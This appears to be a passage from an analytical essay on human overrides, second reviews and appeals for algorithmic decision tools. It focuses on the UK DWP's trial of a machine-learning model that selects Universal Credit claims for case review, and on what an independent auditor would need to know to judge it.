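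The model doesn't support limiting overrides either. In it, overrides never do harm, so a limit can only make things worse. The argument for a limit is that many overrides are mistakes. Suppose the agency with 1,000 cases allowed only 25 overrides. If officials gave up half of their overrides at random, 65 decisions would be wrong, and if they kept all 10 good ones, 55 would be. Both are better than the 80 wrong decisions without a limit, but worse than the 50 the tool would get wrong alone. A limit works well only if officials can tell their good overrides from their bad ones, in which case they probably wouldn't need a limit.

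A limit on overrides would also be unfair where people have a legal right to a benefit. A claimant who qualifies should not lose her money because the official has already used the last override. Limits make more sense for housing, where the number of places is already limited.

### Second reviewers and appeals

A second reviewer is a less arbitrary safeguard. If two officials each independently catch 60% of errors, together they catch 84%. The second official's judgment is unlikely to be independent if she knows that her colleague and the tool agree, so she should form her own view before seeing theirs. A second review doubles the work, so an agency might reserve it for the decisions that could do the most harm.

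If a supervisor reviews only the cases in which officials override a recommendation, officials will learn that accepting it is the safe choice, as ICE officers may have learned. Sending the supervisor a random share of accepted recommendations as well would weaken the incentive to accept.

Appeals can reveal mistakes that no internal check would find, because a claimant knows facts that never reached the file. But appeals reveal only a fraction of all mistakes. Suppose half of the 80 wrong decisions in the example are wrongful refusals, and a quarter of those lead to an appeal. The agency then hears about 10 of its 80 mistakes. It could learn about more by phoning a random sample of people it has refused and asking whether the facts in the decision are correct.

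### The Universal Credit trial

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. The DWP checks some claims through Targeted Case Reviews, which may find underpayments, overpayments or possible fraud, according to Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*. Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Case Reviews*, describe an earlier risk-based system that assessed every claim older than six months and suggested which ones to review. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the department was testing a machine-learning model to help select claims.

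The department promises that its staff will always make the decisions on selected cases. This protects claimants from a wrong result, but not from a needless review. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group at York Law School, found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error. Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of a parliamentary report gives a total of 1.15 million reviews since August 2022. If the 21% applies to all of them, more than 900,000 found no payment error. Some needless reviews are unavoidable, but a model that chose claims better would reduce their number, which is a good reason to test one.

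An auditor would need much more than the department has made public.

| Question | What is public | What an auditor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model choose well? | 21% of reviews find an error | Separate error rates for claims chosen by the model, by the earlier system and at random |
| Do staff judge the chosen claims correctly? | Staff make every decision | Blind re-decisions, planted cases and appeal results |
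| Do some groups bear more of the burden? | Existing equality standards apply | Rates of selection, error and reversal for each group |
| Do staff have time to check? | The team had 887 reviewers in 2023 | Cases per reviewer and minutes per review |
| When would the trial have failed? | The department will consider alternatives if the model disappoints | A target set before the trial began |

The random group matters most. If 10% of randomly chosen claims contain an error, finding errors in 21% of selected claims is about twice as good as chance, but if 20% do, the selection adds almost nothing. The department lacks a similar baseline for an older model, which looks for fraud in advance payments to new claimants. According to Beyond the Vote's summary of a letter from the department, estimates of this fraud fell from £20–85 million in 2021/22 to £0–60 million in 2024/25, but they were made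 without a formal programme of random checks. The ranges overlap so much that the fraud may not have fallen.

Reviewers may also treat a claim more suspiciously if they know a model selected it. An unexplained payment from a relative could look like a gift in an ordinary file but like hidden income in one the model selected. The department could test this safely by giving reviewers identical invented files, half with a note saying the model had selected them.

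In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals the department had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic, such as age or disability. According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a minister replied that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The reply is consistent with the trial, since a case review is not a fraud investigation, but it gave no rates, either overall or for different groups. According to IBTimes UK, the Administrative Fairness Lab says the department's previous tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK.

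The department also says that some of the model's criteria must stay secret, which is reasonable because fraudsters could adapt to them. But it could publish every figure in the right-hand column of the table without revealing the criteria, and let an independent auditor inspect the criteria in private. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's published fairness assessment of the older model, sets a precedent by discussing statistical results and safeguards. The department has been less open about case reviews. In the Rightsnet forum thread *There will always be a human intervention*, welfare advisers found that it had heavily redacted its data protection assessments of the earlier automation. In one assessment, the words used as the thread's title are the only part of the relevant passage left unredacted.

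The value of the reviews is uncertain too. The department told IBTimes UK that the reviews had saved £1.7 billion, while the parliamentary report in February 2026 put the savings at £581 million. The later figure covers a longer period and may count savings differently, for example by including future payments that the department expects to avoid. An auditor would need to know how the savings were counted, because the department plans to spend £300–400 million a year on the programme.

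The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* (October 2026) found that the Department for Work and Pensions tests and refines ideas before using them widely. While a model is still on trial, the department can choose at random which claims go through it. If it introduces the model everywhere first, it will have no comparison group.
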